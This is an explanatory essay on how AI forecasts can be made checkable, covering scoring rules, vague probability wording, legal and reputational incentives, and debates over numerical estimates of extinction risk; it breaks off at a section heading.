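# Why public forecasters of AI risk hedge, overclaim or admit error, and what would reward checkable claims

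## What makes a forecast about AI checkable, and who judges it

Executives, academics, research groups and amateurs publicly forecast what artificial intelligence will be able to do, by when, and with what consequences. Governments and investors act on these forecasts. Some concern progress, such as the year in which machines could do most paid work, and others concern harm, up to human extinction. Estimates differ by decades, and many disputes are never settled because people state their views in a form that nobody can later mark right or wrong. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP), describe a public debate full of bold claims that rarely ends in "precise, falsifiable forecasts". Their remedy is a regular survey of 339 experts, who put numbers on their expectations.

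The practice of scoring experts' predictions owes a lot to the psychologist Philip Tetlock. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) describes how Tetlock began in the 1980s to collect verifiable predictions from political and economic specialists, then waited to see which came true. The specialists barely beat chance. Later tournaments identified a small group who did much better, whom Tetlock called superforecasters. Most had finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a contest run by a US intelligence research agency. Their questions were mainly about world events over short periods. Tetlock could not have made either finding if participants had been free to answer "soon" or "possibly".

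### From a vague claim to a checkable one

The forecast "AI will soon crack the great unsolved problems of mathematics" is hard to check because "soon" could mean two years or twenty, "crack" could mean a full solution or some useful help, and the speaker has not listed the problems. Someone who said this in 2025 could claim to have been right after almost any outcome.

A checkable forecast names a definite event, such as AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven of these problems in 2000 and offered a million dollars for each. Mathematicians had solved one when Murphy and colleagues asked their panel about the rest. The choice of event can also shift the predicted date by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) compares two answers from the same 2023 survey of AI researchers.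 The median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. For "full automation of labor", which also requires employers to deploy the machines, it was 2116.

Without a date, though, the claim still cannot be shown false, because a solution could always come later. Adding the deadline "by the end of 2030" makes the claim false if no solution has been found by then.

A checkable forecast should also include a probability. Two people may both say "by 2030" when one is nearly certain and the other thinks it only slightly more likely than not. Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster and a co-author of the LEAP paper, gives his numbers in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*: 2% by 2027, 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040. The median expert on the panel said 20.4% for 2030. Numbers let a reader compare forecasters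 and see how far one forecaster has moved since last year. However, no single outcome can refute a 40% forecast, so testing it takes a series of forecasts.

The last part of a checkable forecast, after the event, date and probability, is the resolution rule. It is fixed in advance and settles what evidence counts and who decides. The LEAP question covered AI solving a problem or substantially assisting in solving it. "Solved" means that the Clay Institute has recognised the solution. "Substantially assisted" means that five mathematicians from the relevant field would agree that the AI's part was original and important, and that people probably could not have produced it alone.

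### One proof, several verdicts

Events have since put that question to a hard test. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the Millennium problem about how prime numbers are distributed. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), the proof consists of roughly 17 million lines of code that a computer can check step by step. Two bodies associated with the proof-checking language Lean endorsed it the next day. A reader of Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) would reasonably think the question was closed.

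Under the LEAP rule, the answer for 2027 will still almost certainly be no. The Clay Mathematics Institute considers a proposed solution only after a qualifying outlet has published it, two years have passed, and mathematicians around the world have generally accepted it. Mayland put the probability near zero because he had found the two-year condition in the fine print. Alpöge released code without a paper to explain it, so the two years may not have started. The answer for 2030 is also uncertain. For the Poincaré conjecture, the one problem on the Institute's list with a recognised solution, the Institute's announcement came seven years after publication. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, welcomes the Riemann proof as historic but defends the "unhurried nature" of the evaluation.

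The question *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), on the forecasting site Metaculus, requires that the AI be "operating independently" and that the proof appear in a peer-reviewed journal. Alpöge guided the search, so the Riemann proof probably fails the independence requirement even if a journal publishes it.

Mayland's 2% will therefore earn a near-perfect score, while a newspaper reader who remembers only "2% by 2027" will think he was badly wrong. His number was largely a forecast about the Institute's procedures. He recognized the general problem, remarking that if a question is badly defined, a hundred people may be forecasting a hundred different questions. A strict rule guarantees a verdict on the event as written, but that event may differ somewhat from what people cared about.

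The Clay Institute is at least outside the AI industry and publishes its rules. Other forecasts have more problematic judges. Murphy and colleagues also asked their panelists to predict whether the average panelist will describe AI progress in 2030 as slow, moderate or rapid, so the panel will judge its own forecast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than keep the world's best human team without AI. Only the company can know whether it has that preference, and it may never act on it. It might also have commercial reasons to announce that point early or keep quiet about it. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions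 be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, and the case for independence seems at least as strong for whoever resolves the forecasts.

### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated if the stated probabilities match the frequencies, so that, for example, about 70% of all the events given 70% happen. Checking this takes many events. Among ten independent forecasts made at 70%, luck alone typically moves the share that come true by about 14 percentage points, so a record of six out of ten doesn't show whether the forecaster is well calibrated. Among a hundred, the typical swing falls to about five points, and a forecaster whose 70% events happen only 60% of the time starts to be distinguishable from a well-calibrated one. AI forecasting has far fewer than a hundred resolved forecasts on its biggest questions. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of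 resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

Calibration alone is also too easy to achieve. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) worked through ten rain forecasts for a period when it rained three times. Someone who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated but little help to anybody deciding whether to carry an umbrella.

Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, proposed a score that also rewards telling wet days from dry ones. For a yes/no event, the Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Always saying 50% scores 0.25, and being certain and wrong scores 1. (Brier's original formula added the errors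 for rain and no rain, so it ran from 0 to 2. The numbers here are on the 0-to-1 scale.) In his example, always forecasting 30% scores 0.21, while the actual forecasts, which varied with the weather, score about 0.095.

### Why the honest number is the best number

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability *p* but states *x*. The score the forecaster should expect is:

*p*(1 − *x*)² + (1 − *p*)*x*²

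= (*x* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The forecaster's stated probability doesn't affect the last term. The term before it is zero when *x* equals *p* and positive otherwise, so stating any probability other than the one the forecaster believes makes the expected score worse. A scoring rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule. If the forecaster believes 60%, stating 60% gives an expected score of 0.24, which *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) also finds. Stating 90% raises the expected score to 0.33, and stating 100% raises it to 0.40.

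Squaring matters because if the penalty were the plain distance between forecast and outcome, the same forecaster would do better by exaggerating, with an expected penalty of 0.48 for honesty and 0.40 for claiming certainty. Counting only whether the forecast landed on the right side of 50% does not punish honesty, but as *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) points out, it cannot distinguish between forecasts on the same side, so 51% and 99% get the same score.

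The algebra assumes that a forecaster wants only a low expected score, so it doesn't cover someone who also wants a headline, a grant or first place in a contest.

### The most likely year and the median year

Many AI forecasts are spread over years, and people tend to quote them as one year. Suppose a forecaster assigns these probabilities to the arrival of some AI system:

| Year | Chance it arrives in that year | Chance it has arrived by the end of that year |
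|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 20% | 28% |
| 2028 | 15% | 43% |
| 2029 | 10% | 53% |
| 2030 | 7% | 60% |
| Later | 40% | 100% |

The modal year, the single most likely one, is 2027, assuming the last 40% is spread thinly over many later years. The median year, by which arrival is as likely as not, is 2029, when the running total passes 50%. Both correctly summarize the same belief, but a person who reports only "2027" leaves out the forecaster's 72% chance that the system won't arrive by the end of that year. This happened with the well-known scenario *AI 2027*, to which Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) later added a note saying that 2027 was their modal year and their medians were somewhat later.

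### Claims about progress and claims about catastrophe

Forecasts of progress can meet all these requirements within a few years. The median LEAP expert expects generative AI to assist with 18% of US work hours by 2030, and that share can be measured in 2030. Forecasts of test scores resolve even sooner. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviewed a set of them soon after the year ended.

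It helps to ask what sort of progress a forecast predicts. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists (probably inside the company that built it), when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it has measurable effects on society. A computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

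A forecast of a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction this century is hard to check. If extinction happens, nobody will be left to score the forecast. If it does not, the forecaster scores 0.01 and a rival who said 1% scores 0.0001. Both scores look excellent, but they would not be known until around 2100, and there is no run of similar centuries against which to check calibration. Harford also notes that people often issue predictions to shape the future. A warning that leads governments to act may prevent what it describes, and afterwards it would look much like a false alarm.

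The best available substitute for testing a forecast of catastrophe is to test forecasts of the steps that lead up to it, most of which concern AI progress. Epoch AI found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 also tended to forecast faster gains on tests, so results on those tests bear somewhat on the dispute over dates. But a person can expect rapid gains on tests and still think powerful AI is decades away, because they consider the tests a poor guide to it. A good record of forecasting the speed of progress is also weak evidence about whether the resulting systems would be dangerous, which is the main disagreement between people who worry about catastrophe and people who don't.

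### Who forecasts, and for whom

The heads of the leading AI companies are the most quoted forecasters. By Murphy and colleagues' account, they predict human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, much earlier than most of the panel. They depend on investors, customers and recruits, and on governments that might regulate them. Academic researchers depend on funders and on the peers who review their work. Sceptics, such as economists who expect at most a modest boost to productivity, are often academics who depend on the same groups, but they also get calls from journalists who want a dissenting view.

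Specialist forecasting groups such as the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, depend on being read and cited, and many rely on donors. Superforecasters depend on their accuracy records, as does the business of Good Judgment, the company that certifies them. When the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, summarised a survey on when AI would overtake superforecasters, Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objected that the summary had lost the nuance of the full report. The objection may well be fair, but the company would have had reason to make it even if it were not.

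The main audience for survey panels is policymakers. Murphy and colleagues deliberately recruited the experts officials would be most inclined to consult, with funding from the foundation Open Philanthropy and the donor Craig Falls. A panelist has less to gain from a striking answer than a chief executive does, because the published result is usually a median.

### Four ways to go wrong

These audiences can distort a forecast in several ways that are worth distinguishing. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 40% chance that AI will solve a Millennium problem by 2030.

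- **Hedging** is wording the claim so loosely that no outcome could show it wrong. Mayland recalls that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in early 2025 that the company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem. "Might" would have survived any result.
- **Shading** is stating a number that differs from one's real belief because of how people will receive it: 20%, say, to stay close to the other experts. Meteorologists call this hedging too, and it is the behaviour that worried Brier in 1950.
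- **Overclaiming** is stating more confidence, or an earlier or larger effect, than one's evidence supports. The forecaster who says 90% here is both shading and overclaiming. Someone who sincerely believes 90% on thin evidence is only overclaiming, and a proper scoring rule will not stop them, although a long enough record will expose them.
- **Reinterpretation** is changing, once the outcome is known, what the forecast is supposed to have meant. An optimist who promised a solution by 2027 may explain that a computer-checked proof was always enough. A sceptic who ruled it out may explain that help from a human mathematician disqualifies it. Without a resolution rule written down beforehand, nobody can show that either of them is wrong.

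## Why vague wording is the safe choice

A forecaster who knows how to make a checkable claim can still have good reasons not to. Investors, reporters and voters do not calculate Brier scores. They remember some predictions and forget others, so anyone who depends on them has to care which predictions they remember.

Suppose an analyst believes there is a 70% chance that an AI-run cyberattack will black out a major city by the end of 2030. The analyst can publish that number or say that AI "could soon threaten power grids".

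| What the analyst says | The blackout happens | The blackout does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Precise: "a 70% chance by the end of 2030" | Gains credit for a hit, though it fades fast because everyone is now writing about the blackout | Loses: critics can quote a dated miss for years |
| Vague: "could soon threaten power grids" | Gains much of the same credit, since the warning is on record | Loses nothing: "could" is still true and "soon" has no end date |

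A vague forecast earns less credit than a precise one if it comes true, but it carries no penalty if it doesn't. Whether vagueness is the better choice depends on how large the penalty for a precise miss is. To illustrate with invented numbers, say a precise hit earns 1 point, a vague hit earns half a point, and a vague miss loses nothing. If a precise miss loses 1 point, the precise claim has the higher expected score whenever the analyst is more than 67% sure. If people remember misses three times as strongly as hits, so that a precise miss loses 3 points, the analyst needs to be 86% sure, and few interesting questions about AI in 2030 allow that much confidence.

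Failed predictions probably hurt a forecaster's reputation more than successful ones help it. A failed prediction with a date on it can be traced to the person who made it, and that person's rivals have every reason to bring it up. When a prediction comes true, attention goes to the event, and by then plenty of people will say they saw it coming. Forecasts with probabilities below 50% do even worse, because a careless reader will think an analyst who gave a 30% chance of a blackout was wrong if it happens and alarmist if it doesn't.

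Saying nothing is also risky, because an expert on AI security who never mentioned power grids will look foolish after a blackout. A vague warning protects against that too. Some audiences reward boldness, so many forecasters name a year anyway.

### "Serious possibility"

In March 1951 the US Board of National Estimates, which wrote the government's joint intelligence forecasts, concluded that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a board member, recalls in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability* that a few days later the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked him what odds the board had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled, because he and his staff had thought the phrase meant much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all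 agreed to the sentence, what odds they had meant. One had meant 20 to 80, another 80 to 20, and the rest something in between.

No attack came, so on the scale used here, where lower is better, the member who put the chance at 20% would have scored 0.04 and the member who put it at 80% would have scored 0.64. The published sentence fit both estimates, and the board had not noticed that its members disagreed.

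Kent thought vague wording was more than carelessness. He wrote that analysts hate making estimates that are difficult but possible, and look for an expression that "absolves us completely of the responsibility" or at least distances them from the judgment. "Appears" and "reportedly" do this well because they don't say who is judging. Readers contributed too. If an analyst called something impossible to estimate, officials would ask what he was paid for and threaten to take the question to people who knew less. Analysts often responded with a string of ifs and left the reader to make the estimate.

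Kent's remedy was a chart that gave numbers to five phrases. "Almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about 6 points, and "probable" meant 75%, down to "almost certainly not" at 7%. He reserved "possible" for events to which nobody could assign odds, and wanted no adjective in front of it. Some colleagues liked the chart and others laughed. A group he called the poets thought he was giving language a false exactness. He gave up on printing the chart in every estimate.

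The same thing happened with higher stakes in 1961. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) recounts that the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that the Bay of Pigs invasion would topple Fidel Castro at about 30%, but their paper for President Kennedy said the plan had "a fair chance of success". The officer who wrote it expected readers to take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable.

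### What readers hear

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, later adopted something like Kent's chart. Its authors choose from seven phrases, and every report lists the official range for each. "Very likely" means above 90%, "likely" above 66%, "unlikely" below 33% and "very unlikely" below 10%. This should be close to the best case for expressing probabilities in words.

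Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, asked 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois to read 13 sentences from the panel's 2007 climate report, some slightly altered, and estimate the probability its authors had in mind. A quarter of the volunteers put "very likely" below 70%. Among those who saw only the words, the median reading of "very unlikely" was 33%, the same as for "unlikely". Letting some volunteers open the official table of probability ranges with a click helped only a little. Printing the range next to the phrase helped more, cutting the share of readings outside the official range from 53% to 41%.

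Double negatives may explain some of the confusion over the "unlikely" phrases. In one sentence, it was "very unlikely" that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent". But double negatives can't explain how people read "very likely", which appeared in plain sentences.

The pattern also held outside Illinois. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) reports a similar test in 24 countries and 17 languages. People everywhere read the phrases as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. According to Fordham University's account of the study, the vast majority took "very likely" to mean around 70%. When people saw only words, 27% of readings matched the official meaning, compared with 40% when they also saw numbers, according to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*.

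These results suggest that vague wording is worse for the public than for the forecaster, because it understates likely dangers and exaggerates unlikely ones. A scientist who is 95% sure of a danger and writes "very likely" will sound about 70% sure. One who thinks a catastrophe has a 3% chance and writes "very unlikely" may leave readers thinking the chance is closer to one in three.

Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, proposed redrawing the official ranges to fit what people already think the words mean. He and his colleagues derived new ranges from Americans' answers and checked them against British and Australian ones. Agreement rose from 26% to about 40%, so most interpretations still fell outside the ranges. He notes that people prefer words anyway, because words feel natural and exact numbers can suggest more precision than the speaker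 has.

### How much accuracy the words throw away

That worry about false precision is testable. If forecasters can't tell 60% from 70%, then rounding their numbers into a few broad categories shouldn't make them less accurate, and might even help by making overconfident forecasts less extreme. Friedman and colleagues tried this on 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people in the tournaments that identified the superforecasters. They sorted the forecasts into categories matching the terms that intelligence analysts use, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its category, and recalculated the Brier scores.

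| Categories | Corresponding wording | Average worsening of Brier score, all forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | "We judge", "we believe" | 31.4% | 562% |
| 3 | Low, moderate or high confidence | 11.8% | 236% |
| 7, equal widths | "Remote" to "almost certain" | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| 7, official 2015 widths | The same scale with narrower ends | 0.7% | 6.1% |

Rounding worsened the superforecasters' scores by such large percentages partly because those scores were already close to zero. Someone who gives 98% to an event that happens scores 0.0004. Rounding that forecast to 75%, the midpoint of the upper half, gives 0.0625, which is more than 150 times worse but still a decent score. Even so, the best forecasters lost the most from rounding, and the average superforecaster could usefully distinguish about 11 levels of probability.

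For everyone else, the losses from using seven well-defined phrases were small. The 0.7% figure is some evidence that a disciplined vocabulary does nearly as well as numbers, but the calculation assumes that a reader who sees "very likely" recovers the midpoint of the intended range. The climate experiments show that most readers don't, so the true loss between forecaster and reader must be larger than the table suggests. The way people talk about AI in public is also much closer to "we judge" and "high confidence" than to any seven-step scale.

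The study's forecasters made their predictions an average of 76 days before the question closed, so the results can't show whether anyone can tell a 60% chance from a 70% chance of an AI development by 2040. They also all gave numbers, which the researchers then rounded, so the study didn't test forecasts made in words. But the ability to use fine distinctions didn't depend on education or skill with numbers, and an hour of training in probability improved it, so the usual excuse that only mathematicians can do this looks weak.

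*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports survey experiments with national security professionals. Contrary to what critics of numbers had feared, those who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering further information. But when the professionals had to produce probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially the least accurate ones. So readers seem to benefit from numbers, but weak forecasters may need training before they use them.

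### "Could", "as early as" and AGI

"Could" has two meanings, and people who write about AI use both. Kent accepted it as a synonym for "possible", and noted that analysts also used it for capability, as when they wrote that the Soviets could develop a certain radar though there was no evidence that they were doing so. "AI could help someone build a biological weapon" might describe what a system can do today or predict what somebody will do with it. Someone who thinks the chance of human extinction from AI is 0.01% and someone who thinks it is 50% can both write "AI could cause human extinction".

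"As early as" gives only the start of a range. The imaginary forecaster in the table of arrival years above, who gave 2026 a probability of 8%, could honestly tell a reporter that the system might arrive "as early as 2026". A colleague who gave 2026 a probability of 60% could use the same words.

The event being forecast can also be vague. People use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for systems that match humans across most intellectual tasks, but they don't agree on which tasks, how well, or who decides. Commentators argued in *Nature* in February 2026 that existing systems already qualified, while many forecasters still place AGI years away. In February 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that "possibly by 2026 or 2027", and "almost certainly no later than 2030", AI would resemble a new country populated by highly intelligent people. "Almost certainly" is firm, about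 93% on Kent's chart, and the deadline is clear. But there is no rule for deciding when such a country has arrived, so in 2031 Amodei and his critics could look at the same systems and each claim to have been right.

Fixing the definition also has a drawback, as the Millennium Prize questions showed. Metaculus has a question on whether machines will reach parity with human intelligence before 2040, and in 2024 its users put the chance at 96%. The question defines parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, agreed with the 96% but thought the definition was too diluted for the answer to mean much for policy. A stricter test, such as AI being able to do 99% of remote jobs, depends on the last few jobs, which employers may reserve for people for legal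 or personal reasons. Someone who wants to know when the world will change a great deal may reasonably prefer a loose milestone to an exact one that doesn't track that change. They can still attach dates and probabilities to the loose milestone and name somebody else to judge whether it has been met.

Official bodies also have reason to choose vague words because their members disagree. Budescu and colleagues suggested in 2009 that the climate panel liked verbal terms partly because they hid differences between its authors. The first full *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio on behalf of some thirty governments and published in January 2025, stated that experts variously thought AI capabilities might advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly. This described the disagreement accurately but excluded almost nothing as a forecast, and a minister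 could not learn from it how many experts held each view. A table of the experts' probabilities would have been just as honest and much more useful.

### What US securities law protects

Companies have legal reasons to choose their words carefully, but the law protects warnings at least as much as vagueness. Congress wanted companies to publish more projections, so under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, investors who lose money usually fail if they sue over a forward-looking statement that the company labelled as such and accompanied with "meaningful cautionary statements" about what could make the results differ. Even without those warnings, the statement is protected unless investors prove that the speaker actually knew it was false. A company that explains the specific risks can therefore forecast an exact revenue figure for 2028 fairly safely.

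Courts also often dismiss legal claims over puffery, meaning optimistic statements so general that no reasonable investor would rely on them. A chief executive who says that the company's AI will transform every industry therefore has little need to add a warning.

The 1995 Act does not protect statements made in connection with a first public offering. It covers only companies that already file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), so most AI start-ups fall outside it too. It also applies only to private lawsuits, so the SEC can still bring its own cases. A company going public faces a tougher rule under the Securities Act of 1933, which lets buyers sue it over a materially false statement in its registration documents without proving intent to deceive.

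Two older and broader principles give such a company some cover. Under the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, judges read an optimistic forecast together with the warnings around it. A federal appeals court applied this in 1993 to bonds for Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino, whose prospectus had warned in detail that the casino might not earn enough to pay its debts. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement merely because it turns out to be wrong, though it can mislead if the company leaves out important facts about its basis. The phrase "we believe", which meant about 75% in Kent's office, marks a statement in a prospectus as an opinion without indicating how confident the company is.

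Companies can list an AI danger in their filings at almost no cost, even if it never happens, but leaving out one that does happen can be expensive. A filing that says AI systems "could" cause serious harm is therefore weak evidence that the company thinks such harm is likely.

### The case against a number for extinction

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best argument for withholding numbers, and it has nothing to do with avoiding blame. They argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity, because a state that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and nobody can justify these estimates. They do not object to forecasting in general, and they largely accept the blogger Scott Alexander's defence of giving probabilities to unique events.

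A forecaster might justify a probability in three ways. The first is past frequency, as when an insurer looks at accidents among similar drivers. AI extinction has no similar cases, and comparisons with animal extinctions or the industrial revolution are little help in judging whether people will lose control of a superintelligent machine. The second is a reliable model. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls with size, but there is no equivalent theory for AI. The third is personal judgment, which might deserve trust if the forecaster had a good enough record.

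In their reply on track records, the most original part of the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor compare two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always states it, while the other never goes below 1% and so turns a one-in-a-million risk into one in a hundred. Because such events almost never happen, the two get nearly identical scores. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take around a hundred million forecasts to detect the exaggeration with the logarithmic score, a proper scoring rule based on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

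They also think the numbers are probably too high. People who believe AI is enormously powerful are more likely to work on it, and in AI safety circles a high "p(doom)", or probability of doom, has become a sign of commitment. The logarithmic score also pushes estimates up, because it gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns 0% to something that happens. They conclude that an unsure forecaster should state the higher end of the range. That is slightly too strong, because a proper scoring rule rewards stating the average, as their own footnote says. But the average can be near the top of the range. For example, a forecaster torn evenly between one in ten and one in ten thousand should state about 5%.

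The estimates they cite do vary widely. In a 2022 tournament on existential risks by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more. Participants were paid to debate for months, but few changed their minds.

Critics replied quickly. The Doom Debates podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) called the essay "a simple misunderstanding of the basics of Bayesian epistemology", the view that probabilities express degrees of belief and need no long run of similar events. This criticism seems misdirected, since the essay had accepted such probabilities as legitimate in principle and questioned whether they are good enough to base policy on.

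A reader who commented on the essay raised a better objection, asking whether the uncertainty doesn't apply to both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is "likely to increase x-risk", meaning existential risk. That is also a claim about the probability of the same unprecedented event, and readers will interpret "likely" in many different ways. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that the 15% p(doom) of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, was about a thousand times higher than anything they would call optimistic, which suggests that they have a rough number in mind. They answer that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. That is a reasonable political principle, but people who think the danger is high will say that those who impose a risk on everyone bear a burden too.

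Removing the numbers would also hide the disagreement. If the 2022 tournament had reported only that both groups considered extinction "unlikely but possible", outsiders could not have seen that the experts' median estimate was eight times the superforecasters'. The figures show quite well what people believe, even though they are poor measurements of the risk.

Another reader raised a difficulty that supports the essay's argument. An asteroid has some chance of hitting the Earth if people do nothing, so a government can work out what a defence would achieve. AI has no such baseline, because people build it, and making it controllable is part of making it work. A minister therefore can't work out from a bare p(doom) how much a particular law would reduce the risk. Forecasts conditional on a given policy would be more relevant, but no easier to score.

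The two have largely kept to their position. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they again deny that probabilities of AI catastrophe have a sound basis, and they recommend making society more resilient through measures that would be worth having whether the risk is large or small. A government can avoid choosing a number when such measures exist, but not when a policy is worthwhile only if the risk is high, as a costly halt to AI development would be. Friedman and colleagues argue that nobody can coherently support a high-stakes decision without believing that its chance of success is large enough to justify the downsides. A minister who rejects the halt has also made that judgment, and voters can't examine it unless the minister says roughly how likely the catastrophe would have to be to change the decision.

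## How reputation and prizes bend a stated number

Forecasters who commit to a number can still have reasons to state one they don't believe, because most want a reputation, a prize or an audience as well as a good Brier score. Economists have studied these motives mainly in professionals who forecast economic growth and company earnings, because those forecasts are public and the outcomes are usually known within a year or so. Different motives can lead forecasters with the same belief to shift their stated numbers in opposite directions.

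### Three forecasts from one belief

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, begin with what an honest forecaster would say. Suppose experts are forecasting the score, out of 100, that the best AI model will get on a new test at the end of the year. Public information points to 40. Economists call this shared starting point the prior. One researcher has also tried an unreleased model, and this private evidence, or signal, would suggest 60 if it were all anyone knew. The honest forecast is a weighted average:

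honest forecast = *w* × private signal + (1 − *w*) × prior

The weight *w* is τ / (τ + ν), where τ is the precision of the signal and ν the precision of the prior. Precision is one divided by the variance, so a noisy signal gets little weight. If the signal and the prior are equally precise, *w* is one half and the honest forecast is 50.

Now suppose the researcher wants employers to think she has excellent sources. After the result, they will judge her by how close her private evidence was. If they assume she is honest, they will infer a signal of 60 from a forecast of 50. But she expects the result to be about 50, so a signal of 60 will probably look ten points off. If she says 45 instead, they will infer a signal of 50, which is her best guess at the result. So she shades her forecast toward what everyone already thinks, and the weight on her private evidence falls from *w* to *w*², here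 from a half to a quarter.

This only works on a trusting audience. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that once listeners understand the incentive, there is no stable arrangement in which forecasters reveal everything they know. Forecasters can still credibly give a cruder message, such as whether they expect a score above or below 40, but listeners learn less from it. So reputation gives forecasters a reason to be vague even when nobody would blame them for a miss.

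A contest has the opposite effect. If a magazine will write a flattering profile of whoever comes closest, the researcher has to consider her rivals' forecasts as well as the likely score. Most rivals will forecast a score near 40, so if she does the same and is right, she will share the credit with many people. Moving her forecast slightly away from 40 barely lowers her chance of being right but noticeably reduces the competition. When a very large number of contestants all reason this way, the weight they put on private evidence rises to about 0.62 in this example.

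| What the researcher wants | Weight on private evidence | Stated forecast |
|---|---|---|
| To be accurate | 0.50 | 50 |
| To look well informed to a trusting audience | 0.25 | 45 |
| To win a contest against many rivals | 0.62 | 52 |

The shading toward 40 also depends on the researcher not knowing how good a forecaster she is. Better forecasters have better private evidence, so their honest forecasts fall further from the prior, and someone who is confident of her ability may exaggerate her distance from the prior to show it. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite Owen Lamont's finding that older economic forecasters tend to deviate more from the consensus. An eminent AI scientist can probably give an unusual date with less risk to her reputation than a doctoral student can.

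Most of the data suggest that forecasters exaggerate how far they differ from the consensus. In most of the studies that Ottaviani and Sørensen review, forecasts above the consensus tended to turn out too high and those below it too low, as the contest model implies. The evidence is strongest for analysts of company earnings. Some economists doubt that the pattern is statistically solid, since forecasters tend to make the same errors at the same time. Sincere overconfidence would also produce this pattern, so it is hard to distinguish from strategy. A 1997 analysis concluded that participants in an anonymous survey faced much the same incentives as people who sign their forecasts. That is odd if forecasters are motivated by fame, although the participants may be submitting numbers they have already published elsewhere.

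### Following the first speaker

Forecasters often speak in turn, and the later ones know what the earlier ones said. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, argued that managers who care about their reputations may copy other managers' investments and ignore their own information. They assumed that good managers tend to see the same things. If two managers disagree, observers will suspect that neither is much good, so the second to decide is safer agreeing with the first.

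In a 2000 comment on that paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that herding doesn't need this assumption. Suppose Ann and then Bob must say publicly whether AI will pass a certain exam next year. Public information puts the chance at 60%. Each has private evidence that is right 70% of the time, and each wants to look like a good judge. Ann's evidence points to a pass, so she says yes. Bob's evidence points to a fail. It cancels out Ann's, which leaves him at 60%, so he will look better if he says yes too. He would also have said yes if his evidence had agreed with hers, so anyone who hears both experts say yes has learned only what Ann knew.

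If Bob honestly stated a probability, he would say 60% with his contrary evidence and 89% if his evidence had agreed with Ann's, so listeners could tell which evidence he had. His yes-or-no answer would be yes in both cases. An open letter about AI has the same weakness when people sign it after reading the earlier signatures, and the hundredth name may add very little information.

### Paid in publicity

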